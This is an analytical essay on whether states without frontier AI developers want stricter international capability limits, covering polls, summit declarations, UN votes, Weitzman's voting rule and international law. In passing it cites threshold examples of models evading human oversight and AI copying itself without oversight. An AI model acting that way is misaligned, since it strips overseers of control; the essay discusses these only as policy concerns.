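Ipsos (2026) polled people in 32 countries, and the regional averages are below. Many people said AI made them both excited and nervous, so the figures can add up to more than 100%.

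| Region | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64 | 52 |
| Latin America | 56 | 47 |
| Europe | 39 | 50 |
| North America | 29 | 65 |

Public attitudes to AI in rich non-developer states are closer to those in the United States than to those in Indonesia. In Britain, 62 per cent of people were nervous and 29 per cent excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* reports that 58 per cent of New Zealanders expected AI to make the job market worse and only 20 per cent thought it would improve the economy.

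Stanford HAI's AI Index uses Ipsos data for many of its international comparisons, so it is not an independent check on that data. Its chapter on opinion shows that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose in many of 30 countries between 2022 and 2025. That trend may have ended, since the share fell between 2025 and 2026 in 17 of the 28 countries Ipsos surveyed in both years.

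The largest of these studies, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, was a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025 by researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, a group that includes China, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. Still, across all the countries, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws.

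### Why many emerging economies are more hopeful

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers an earlier survey of 30 countries, found that the countries where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy. This fits the objection that extra income matters more to poorer people.

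Experience with AI may be part of the reason too. In the Melbourne study, half of respondents in emerging economies said they had some training in AI, compared with about a third in advanced ones. Someone who lives far from a doctor may also value a mediocre medical chatbot that a Swiss patient would find useless. An office worker in Toronto who expects AI to take her job has a salary to lose, which a street trader in Lagos does not. But a call-centre worker in Manila has as much reason to worry as the office worker in Toronto.

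People in poorer countries have also heard less about AI. In the 2025 Pew survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Learning more may not make people in poorer countries worried. Within countries, the same survey found more excitement among young people and heavy internet users, who are also the most likely to know about AI.

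### Online samples and general questions

Part of the apparent hopefulness comes from who answers the surveys. Ipsos and the Melbourne researchers recruited mostly online. In Indonesia or South Africa, an online panel has too many urban, university-educated people with above-average incomes, who are the most likely to gain from AI. Pew interviewed people in person in many poorer countries and so reached some who are rarely online.

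Brazil was among the most worried countries in Pew's survey, whereas Ipsos found more excitement than nervousness in Latin America as a whole. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different questions and Brazil is only one country in the region. None of the three surveys covered a low-income country, so they provide no evidence about opinion in the states with the clearest interest in stricter limits.

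The questions are a bigger problem than the samples. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and Ipsos asked about products and services that use it. A woman in Bangkok could love her translation app and still want a ban on models that can design a pathogen. An American who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking about her job, her children's homework or faked videos. We can learn very little from their answers about what either would accept to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

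A poll by the research firm Public First came somewhat closer. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. The countries included Nigeria, India, Vietnam and South Africa. But this poll didn't separate worry about catastrophe from worry about unemployment either, and the pollsters didn't ask what people would give up for safety. To find out whether Nigerians want stricter limits than Americans do, a pollster would have to ask both whether they would wait, say, three years for better models if the delay cut the risk of a disaster by a given amount.

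Pew also asked whom people trust to regulate AI, which bears more directly on unequal exposure. More people trusted their own country or the European Union than trusted the United States or China. In the median country, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Most people outside the developer states seem unwilling to leave the rules to the governments that now have the most power over frontier models. This distrust does not show that they want tighter limits, because they might be just as unhappy with a strict American rule as with a lax one.

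### Official awareness and technical capacity

Officials can miss a danger as easily as voters can. In his essay *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that the governments of most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is progressing. His main evidence is their response to the chip export rules that the Biden administration announced in January 2025. The rules sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. India was in the second tier, and the European Union's members were split between two tiers. Leicht writes that the rules drew no meaningful public reaction and little attention from top leaders, and that only the United Arab Emirates bargained seriously for better terms. The Trump administration later withdrew the rules.

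He overstates the silence a little. Two European commissioners publicly objected to the rules the day they were announced, and Polish ministers complained about their country's place in the second tier. But they objected to having fewer chips, and nobody in the dispute was asking for safer models. The essay also predates the access cut and the Australian breach of 2026, from which many ministers probably learned more about frontier AI than they had from any briefing.

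Greater awareness might not lead governments to ask for stricter limits. Leicht expects that a middle power that understood AI would mostly want to import more of it and would make larger concessions to the United States to get it. He thinks countries that had already missed their chance to benefit would try to slow AI down, for example by withholding chipmaking machines or regulating AI heavily at home. This is roughly what the grid predicts. A government may learn that AI could be useful enough that limits would mean giving up a lot, or dangerous enough to leave its people exposed, and its position depends on which it learns first and believes more. According to Leicht, European officials have often learned neither from visits by the heads of AI companies, because they suspect them of exaggerating to make a sale.

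Even an alert government may be unable to find out how exposed it is. When West Germany feared for its forests, it surveyed them every year and spent about 250 million marks on some 660 research projects between 1982 and 1988. To do the same for AI, a country would need to have people who can test frontier models for dangerous abilities and companies willing to let them, as Britain does. When ten governments and blocs founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, Kenya was the poorest member and the only African one.

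Countries can partly make up for this by sharing scientists. Tuvalu never had to build its own climate models, because the UN's panel published its findings for everyone, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives ministries in Malawi and Peru a free summary of the evidence on AI risks. But a general report won't reveal which of Malawi's payment systems or hospital networks a frontier model could break into. Even Australia learned about the security flaw in its health portal only because OpenAI told it.

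## What governments without frontier developers have asked for

If governments acted on their exposure to AI's risks and benefits, those without frontier developers would ask for stricter capability limits than the United States and China do. Since 2023, governments have signed declarations on AI and voted on it several times at the United Nations, but very little of this concerned capability limits. Most of it concerned general safety, access to AI, or weapons, and a government can support measures on all three without wanting any limit on what frontier models can do.

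### The Seoul promise on thresholds

The first major declaration was too general to show which governments wanted strict limits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI should be safe, trustworthy and responsible. Out-Law News' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety* lists the United States, China and India among the signatories.

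Six months later, on 22 May 2024, ministers in Seoul came closer to a capability limit. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a statement that the UK government called the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The ministers wanted to identify when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without appropriate safeguards, for example by helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. MLex (2024) also gives the example of models that evade human oversight.

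Countries ranging from Switzerland and Japan to Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, "The World and Japan" Database). The United States, which has frontier developers, signed it too. China, which also has them, attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, MLex reports.

The promise was also weak, because the ministers agreed to work on thresholds without setting any, and a developer with good enough safeguards could still have exceeded a threshold. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that the leaders of ten countries and the EU had signed a broader declaration the day before.

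At the next two summits, governments talked more about access. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists accessibility and smaller digital divides first among the priorities in the Paris statement of February 2025. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with voluntary initiatives attached. Neither summit produced the thresholds ministers had promised to work on in Seoul.

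### The leaders' call of September 2026

The clearest request from governments without frontier developers is a joint statement that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

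According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, under agreements those states have accepted. If they find a violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The leaders did not explain who would set the AI thresholds or what states would do once they had met.

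The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) said the leaders urged binding safety measures, which is somewhat stronger than what they wrote. Mandatory testing would bind companies if governments wrote it into law, but it would set a condition on release without capping capability. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not explicitly ask for a slowdown. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Aguirre (*Statement*, 2026) welcomed the calls made at the UN but wanted more practical solutions.

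### Who signed it

All 22 original signatories were in office, and they came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eighteen were heads of state or government. Neither the United States nor China signed, as one would expect from the argument. But Britain, France, Japan, India and Brazil did not sign either, although the statement remained open to other leaders.

The list fits the argument less well when non-developer states are compared with one another. About three-quarters of the 20 countries are rich, including Norway, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa signed, but no low-income or Latin American country did. On the earlier estimates, rich states have the least reason among non-developers to want strict limits, and low-income states have the most.

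The list may reflect which governments were asked and which had the staff to respond. Norway and Finland probably approached governments they already work with closely, and few foreign ministries in low-income countries have anyone assigned to frontier AI. Malawi's absence is therefore poor evidence that it would oppose a limit, but it does mean the list cannot be used to show that the most exposed countries want the strictest rules.

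Of the 26 countries besides the United States that promised in Seoul in 2024 to work on thresholds, only nine were among the first to sign in 2026. The other 17 included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that effective safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks cross borders, which matches the first premise of the argument. He did not claim that Singapore gets too little of the benefit to justify its share of the risk, and he wanted Singapore to make good use of AI. The leaders' joint text mentions unequal benefits only as something stronger oversight should not make worse.

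### How the United States and China responded

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The vote was about who should assess the technology, since the panel has no power to restrict anyone.

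The Assembly has also set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its agenda covers safe AI, human rights, open models and the gap in AI capacity between countries, but excludes military uses.

| Text | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | General safety | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work on severe-risk thresholds | Signed | Did not sign |
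| Paris statement, February 2025 | Access and inclusion | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Independent assessment | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits | Signed | Signed |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Testing and a possible international institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The two developer states took the same side on only three of the six texts. Both have frontier developers, so hosting them cannot explain why the two states disagreed on the other three. The American position also changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026, although the country's exposure to AI stayed much the same. The United States agreed to work on shared thresholds under Joe Biden. In September 2026, under Donald Trump, it told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась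 принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

At the same meeting, China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. China might sincerely fear a catastrophe, but it is also behind the United States, and international restrictions could slow the leading country more. Its speeches cannot show which motive matters more.

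### Calls from people outside government

Some of the strongest demands come from former government leaders. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control. It urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, a demand much closer to a binding capability limit than anything in the leaders' call.

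Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* lists former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia, Ireland, Taiwan, Argentina and Greece among the supporters of a campaign for global AI rules. CoinGeek counts eight such figures, alongside ten Nobel laureates and more than 70 organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The campaign gave examples of possible red lines, such as AI that copies itself without human oversight, but did not commit its supporters to a specific one. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for.

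Former leaders also supported The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration of 27 March. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, chairs The Elders. KBC Digital's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis* names one serving official among the supporters, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo. Kenya has asked for more oversight fairly consistently. Its ministers had already signed the Seoul statement, and President William Ruto signed the leaders' call six months after the declaration.

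In Britain, more than 125 MPs and peers supported a campaign to have superintelligence treated as a threat to national security, according to Fortune (2026). The British government did not sign the leaders' call. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign, also complained that Britain was being left behind and relied completely on American and Chinese models. She wanted more protection from AI, which could lead Britain to prefer a stricter limit, and a larger British stake in it, which could lead it to prefer a looser one.

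Former presidents can speak without upsetting an ally or losing an election, so their statements may show what some governments would ask for if they did not face those risks. The statements do not commit those governments to anything.

### Votes on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Non-developer states have voted by large majorities for limits on AI in weapons. In 2023 the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted on a resolution expressing concern about weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, China abstained, and India voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger. So India, which has no frontier developer, took a laxer position than the two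 developer states, the United States and China. The following year the full Assembly adopted a similar resolution by 166 votes to 3.

Late in 2025 the Assembly turned to nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders would order a nuclear strike. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives two results:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstentions |
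|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear command, including systems with AI | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |

OKdiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports that Mexico led the first resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. China did not. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted no, compared with three of more than 160 other states. Having nuclear weapons predicts a vote against the resolution much better than having a frontier developer does.

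The second resolution called for little more than informal talks in Geneva, but the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

The most direct test of support for binding rules came in November 2026, at a Geneva conference of members of the UN convention on inhumane weapons. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries backed regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The members agreed only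 to keep working on possible rules until 2028.

A few weeks later, 75 states at a conference on the nuclear ban treaty called for nuclear weapons to stay under full human control and warned against putting AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports.

These votes concern how armies use AI and would leave developers free to build more capable models. A drone can pick its own target with a small image-recognition program far behind the frontier, and a weak model in a nuclear command system could be more dangerous than a much more capable one in a hospital. The supporters differ too. Of the seven countries that proposed the weapons negotiations, only Ireland was among the first to sign the leaders' call on frontier AI.

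Still, the votes give the argument some indirect support. States tend to oppose rules that would take away their weapons and support rules that would only make them safer, as they do with nuclear disarmament. Developer states might resist a capability limit for the same reason. But Russia and Israel resist rules on autonomous weapons even though neither hosts a frontier developer, so the votes mostly reflect arms producers' interests.

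### Governments that ask for access first

Many non-developer states care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms.

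In November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee adopted a Russian resolution on access to AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews reports that the resolution's sponsors wanted wider access for developing countries and opposed a monopoly by a few companies and states. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, claimed that Western governments could not accept even such a simple text.

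The sponsors may have put many governments off, since Russia's partners were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. In July 2024 the Assembly had adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, sponsored by more than 140 countries. The 79 votes therefore probably understate how many governments want more access. The 57 votes against also do not show that Western governments want poor countries to go without AI.

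Governments can ask for both access and limits, as the leaders' call did. One of its requests was for countries in every region to have the expertise to evaluate AI, which would help Kenya find out how exposed it is. Access to the models themselves would instead give Kenya more to lose from a limit. If a government has enough influence to get only access or only limits, its choice shows which it puts first, and so far India seems to have chosen access.

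Several middle powers also want AI capacity of their own. France, Germany and the European Commission planned the European Frontier AI Initiative, which CFG, a Brussels think tank, described as the world's best-funded non-profit AI project. CFG wanted it to develop more reliable models. Germany and the Commission then signed the leaders' call. In her London speech *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compared computing capacity to the essential supplies a country needs in a crisis and argued that Europe must have secure access to it. She added that this had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. Finland can therefore want chips for its hospitals and businesses and still want someone to control the most capable models.

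According to GCSP's article, governments agree more about the gravest dangers than the arguments over access suggest. It claims that governments in very different countries worry about the same four: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. South Korea and China both single out models trained with around 10²⁶ calculations for extra scrutiny. In the United States, Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release.

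If this is right, governments might agree on a limit for the worst capabilities despite their unequal shares, as the two blocs do when harm jumps sharply at a known level. However, nearly all the measures in the article are about testing and reporting. Two governments can both require a company to test whether a model can design a pathogen and still disagree about what should happen if the model passes the threshold.

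### Warnings from inside the AI companies

Some of the most prominent calls to slow AI development in 2026 came from people who build frontier models. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter about slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They also wanted countries to coordinate on the tools for this.

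On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The Straits Times also reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had warned publicly a few days earlier that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10 per cent.

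None of these people speaks for the US government, so their views do not directly contradict a prediction about states. But judging by those views, unequal exposure seems to have only a minor influence on how strict people want to be. An Anthropic engineer with shares in the company has far more to gain from the next model than almost anyone in Kenya. If she wants a slowdown anyway, she may be thinking about other people, or she may consider the danger greater than most governments do.

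Companies could also have commercial reasons to want a slowdown that binds everyone, since it could protect a leader from its competitors or give a lagging company time to catch up. The employees' request for common rules also fits the models of AI races, in which slowing down alone does not benefit a company.

These warnings directly influenced governments without frontier developers. Støre told Norwegian media that he and Stubb had launched their initiative in response to concerns raised by people from AI companies, Anews reports. The initiative came nine days after Amodei's essay, and CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* notes that its request for independent evaluators followed his suggestion. The leaders left out the slowdown he had asked for, so in September 2026 the head of an American developer was publicly asking for more restraint than 20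 governments without a leading developer.

### A cleaner test

The record indicates that since 2025 the US government has resisted international oversight of AI more than most states without frontier developers have. This is far from enough to show that those states want stricter capability limits, because the official texts mostly address other issues and the countries with the most reason to want strict limits said the least.

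Comparing developer states with all other states cannot settle whether unequal exposure leads governments to support strict limits, because there are only two developer states. The United States and China are also nuclear-armed superpowers with vetoes at the Security Council, and might resist an international limit for any of those reasons. A better test would compare the 190 or so other states with one another. If unequal exposure does lead to support, then among states with similar alliances, support for a strict limit should rise as a state's share of the benefits falls relative to its share of the harms.

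UN committees can already vote separately on parts of a draft, as one did in 11 recorded votes before the 2023 vote on autonomous weapons. A draft on frontier AI could have one paragraph limiting models that can design pandemic pathogens and another promising wider access, with a separate vote on each. India could then support wider access without supporting the limit. A country that few governments object to, such as Costa Rica, would be a better sponsor than Russia or the United States.

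Like a good poll question, the paragraph on the limit would have to state a drawback, such as a three-year delay before anyone could use better models for medicine. Researchers would also need to ask officials privately how likely they think a catastrophe is, to distinguish a government's fear of AI from its exposure. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a state that signed a treaty and then went without a better model would provide much stronger evidence than one that voted for a resolution.

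## Whether a stricter preference justifies a stricter limit

Even if better polls and votes showed that non-developer states want stricter limits, that alone would be a poor reason to adopt them, because most of the loss would fall on other people. In the two-bloc example, if the limit were lowered from 1, the best level for the world, to the 0.53 that the rest prefer, the rest would gain 8.2 units and the developer bloc would lose 19.1. The developers' preference is a poor reason for a looser limit for the same reason. If the limit were raised from 1 to 2.4, they would gain 24.5 units and everyone else would lose 122.5.

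The developers' choice does far more damage in that example, but the example's shares are invented. In the next table, the curves are the same, but each group's share of the benefit comes from the earlier estimates and its share of the harm is proportional to its population.

| Who sets the limit | Limit if AI spreads badly | World's loss | Limit if AI spreads well | World's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
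| Developer states | 2.4 | 98 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Rich non-developer states | 1.17 | 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Middle-income non-developer states | 0.59 | 8.4 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Low-income states | 0.24 | 29 | 0.6 | 8 |

If AI spreads well, the world loses four times as much under the limit low-income states prefer as under the limit developer states prefer.

The case for a strict limit also depends on what would happen without it. If developers would otherwise reach 2.4, a treaty limit of 0.59 would leave the world about 90 units better off, even though 0.59 is too strict. If they would stop at 1.2 without a treaty, a treaty limit of 0.6 would make the world worse off.

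### What a very strict limit would involve

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe one of the strictest limits anyone has drafted in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their agreement would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². People could go on using existing models, but developers could no longer train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the upper limit. Anyone keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building.

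Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would go without some useful capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. They think these losses are justified because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They also want to err on the strict side, since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and setting the threshold too high could be disastrous.

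The case for the agreement does not depend on risks and benefits being shared unequally, because extinction would kill Americans too. If the danger is much smaller than the agreement's supporters believe, the Kenyan government could still favour the agreement because Kenyans would give up so little, but that would not give Californians a reason to give up more.

### An activity that one state can impose on everyone

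The economist Martin Weitzman looked for a fair way to settle this kind of disagreement. His example was geoengineering, meaning spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to block about 1 per cent of sunlight and cool the planet. This might cost only about $8 billion a year, so a medium-sized country could do it alone, and everyone else would have to live with the result.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls geoengineering a *free-driver* problem. The country that wants the most of it sets the level for the whole world, so there is too much. He contrasts this with the *free-rider* problem of cutting emissions, where countries do too little because each hopes that others will pay.

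In his model, each citizen of country i has a preferred level of geoengineering, xᵢ, and y is the actual level. Someone who gets too much loses q for every unit above xᵢ. Someone who gets too little loses 1 − q for every unit below it. (Weitzman's own symbol for q is λ, the letter used above for the harm share.) He makes four main assumptions:

- Too much is worse than too little, so q is greater than ½.
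- Everyone has the same q, and people in different countries differ only in their preferred level.
- Geoengineering costs nothing.
- No country can undo what another has done.

Without an agreement, y equals the highest xᵢ of any country, and people everywhere else get more than they want.

To find the best level for the world, let F(y) be the fraction of people who prefer y or less. A small increase costs each of them q and brings everyone else 1 − q. The world's total loss therefore changes at the rate

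qF(y) − (1 − q)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − q).

The world should raise the level of geoengineering until F(y), the share of people who have had enough at level y, reaches 1 − q. Weitzman "somewhat arbitrarily" treats too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little, so q is ¾. At the best level, then, a quarter of the world's people have had enough and three-quarters would still like more.

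Voting can reach that level without anyone calculating it. Under Weitzman's rule, an increase needs the approval of at least three-quarters of voters, and a decrease needs only a quarter. More than three-quarters want an increase when the level is below the best one, and more than a quarter want a decrease when it is above, so the needed change passes in either case. Weitzman suggests an international assembly in which each country's votes are proportional to its population.

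Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive. Few international votes have ever been binding, and he has no good answer for why a country would agree to join.

### Voting on a capability limit

A capability limit has a similar structure. More capability helps some people and harms others, and too much is probably worse than too little. Without an agreement, the least cautious state developing AI decides for everyone.

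Suppose states voted by population under the three-quarters rule and wanted the limits in the table. If AI spreads badly, 91 per cent of the world's people live in states that want a limit above 0.24, so those states could raise it to 0.59. Only 33 per cent live in states that want a higher limit, so it would stay there. If AI spreads well, the same rule gives 0.95. In both cases the middle-income states get the limit they want because they have 58 per cent of the world's people, and an ordinary majority vote would produce the same limits.

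The vote gives a good result if AI spreads well but sets a limit that is clearly too strict if AI spreads badly. Weitzman's rule gives the best level only because he assumes that everyone loses the same amount per unit of error in a given direction. In the two-bloc model, losses grow with the square of the distance from a state's preferred limit. When harm is proportional to population, the best limit is the average of the limits everyone wants, and developer states that want 2.4 raise that average well above 0.59. Those states have only 21 per cent of the vote, however much they would lose.

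Payments could correct this. In the original example, the rest could use their votes to hold the limit at 0.53, and the developer bloc could offer them 10 units to accept a limit of 1. The rest would end up with 12.5 units rather than 10.7, and the developers with 37.5 rather than 28.4. If developers instead had the right to do as they liked, the rest could pay them to come down from 2.4 to 1. Both bargains reach the best limit for the world, but in the first, rich countries pay poor ones for bearing a risk, while in the second, poor countries pay rich ones to reduce it. That difference seems a good reason to give the exposed states the votes. In practice, bargaining among 190 governments would be slow, and any state whose vote mattered could hold out for more.

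The choice of q also matters a great deal. Someone who fears extinction might think setting the limit too high is 19 times as bad as setting it too low. An increase would then need 95 per cent approval, and low-income states with 9 per cent of the world's people could keep the limit at 0.24. Weitzman wanted countries to settle q early, before they knew how it would affect them. It is too late for that with AI, because every government already knows where the developers are.

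### Where the comparison with geoengineering fails

Almost any country with a medium-sized economy could pay for a sunshade, but very few can train a frontier model. This makes a capability limit easier to enforce than a limit on sunshades, since there are fewer states to restrain.

Most of the other differences make it harder. Weitzman thought free-driver problems might be slightly easier to solve than free-rider problems because nobody has to argue over who pays. But a limit on AI means giving up income, and states would lose very different amounts, so they would have to argue about compensation, much as they do about emissions.

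A sunshade also dims the sun for everyone, whereas a state that develops AI can decide who gets the benefits, as the US government did when it cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026. A state's preferred limit depends on whether it expects to keep its access, so the US could change other countries' votes by promising access or threatening to withdraw it.

A vote to reduce geoengineering could take effect fairly soon. Particles from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the Earth by about half a degree, and temperatures were back to normal within a few years. Nobody can withdraw an AI model once its parameters are public, so a later vote for a lower limit could come too late. Under a Weitzman-style rule for AI, the vote would have to come before training or at least before release.

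Finally, other countries would notice aircraft spraying the upper atmosphere, but they cannot see a model that a company uses only internally. Scher and colleagues devote much of their proposed agreement to this problem. It would track new chips from the factory, give inspectors physical access to data centres, and have intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips.

### Consent and harm from outside

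An AI catastrophe that began in California could kill people in Kenya, who cannot vote in American elections. Many political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that, taken literally, this principle would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. The case for a worldwide say is stronger for frontier AI than for most other decisions, because the possible harm is so large and people abroad cannot avoid it.

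But a strict limit also affects the American who would lose her job under it and the patient in Peru waiting for a new drug. The principle supports a shared decision, which could still come out at 1. Defending a stricter limit requires the claim that imposing a harm on people is worse than denying them a benefit of the same size. Most people accept something like this. For example, a factory owner who poisons his neighbour's well does a greater wrong than one who keeps his profits to himself.

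The extra weight would not have to be very large. If harm to the rest of the world counted double in the two-bloc example, the best limit would fall from 1 to 0.57. At a weight of about 2.2, it would be 0.53, the limit the rest of the world prefers.

The objection is that a limit can also cause deaths. A government that stops a company from developing a cure is actively preventing help, and the people who die waiting did not consent either. If their deaths get the same extra weight as other imposed harms, much of the case for a stricter limit disappears. Giving imposed harm extra weight is therefore easiest to defend where the dangerous ability has little medical use, such as breaking into computer networks.

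### Whether states already have a legal duty

International law has long treated serious cross-border harm as a wrong. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and farmland in the state of Washington. It declared that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. That harm had already occurred, whereas a government that objects to a frontier model today would be complaining about harm that has not happened and may never happen.

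Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to close this gap. They argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction. Their argument has two parts:

- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Where a threat is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction.
- The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones, and a state can be responsible when a threat from its territory harms people abroad.

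They recall that small island states used the principle in the 1991 climate talks, when the evidence was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This is a strong moral argument, and it applies at least as well to extinction as to rising seas.

The case that precaution is part of existing law is weak. Druzin and colleagues record much of the contrary evidence in their own footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that the principle covers only the environment. The Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in 2024 and said that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gas pollution, but that case was about the marine environment.

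Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to regulate or only allows them to. If it only allows them to, it could help Brazil defend an import ban on an untested model, but it wouldn't oblige the United States to restrain OpenAI. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their models are safe. They concede that this reading of precaution has too little international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof this way in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

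The right to life is more promising, because the UN Human Rights Committee interprets it to cover "reasonably foreseeable" threats that are not yet imminent. Druzin and colleagues cite a case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas, and the committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. But the outcome gives their argument little support. In 2022 the committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to family life and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to act.

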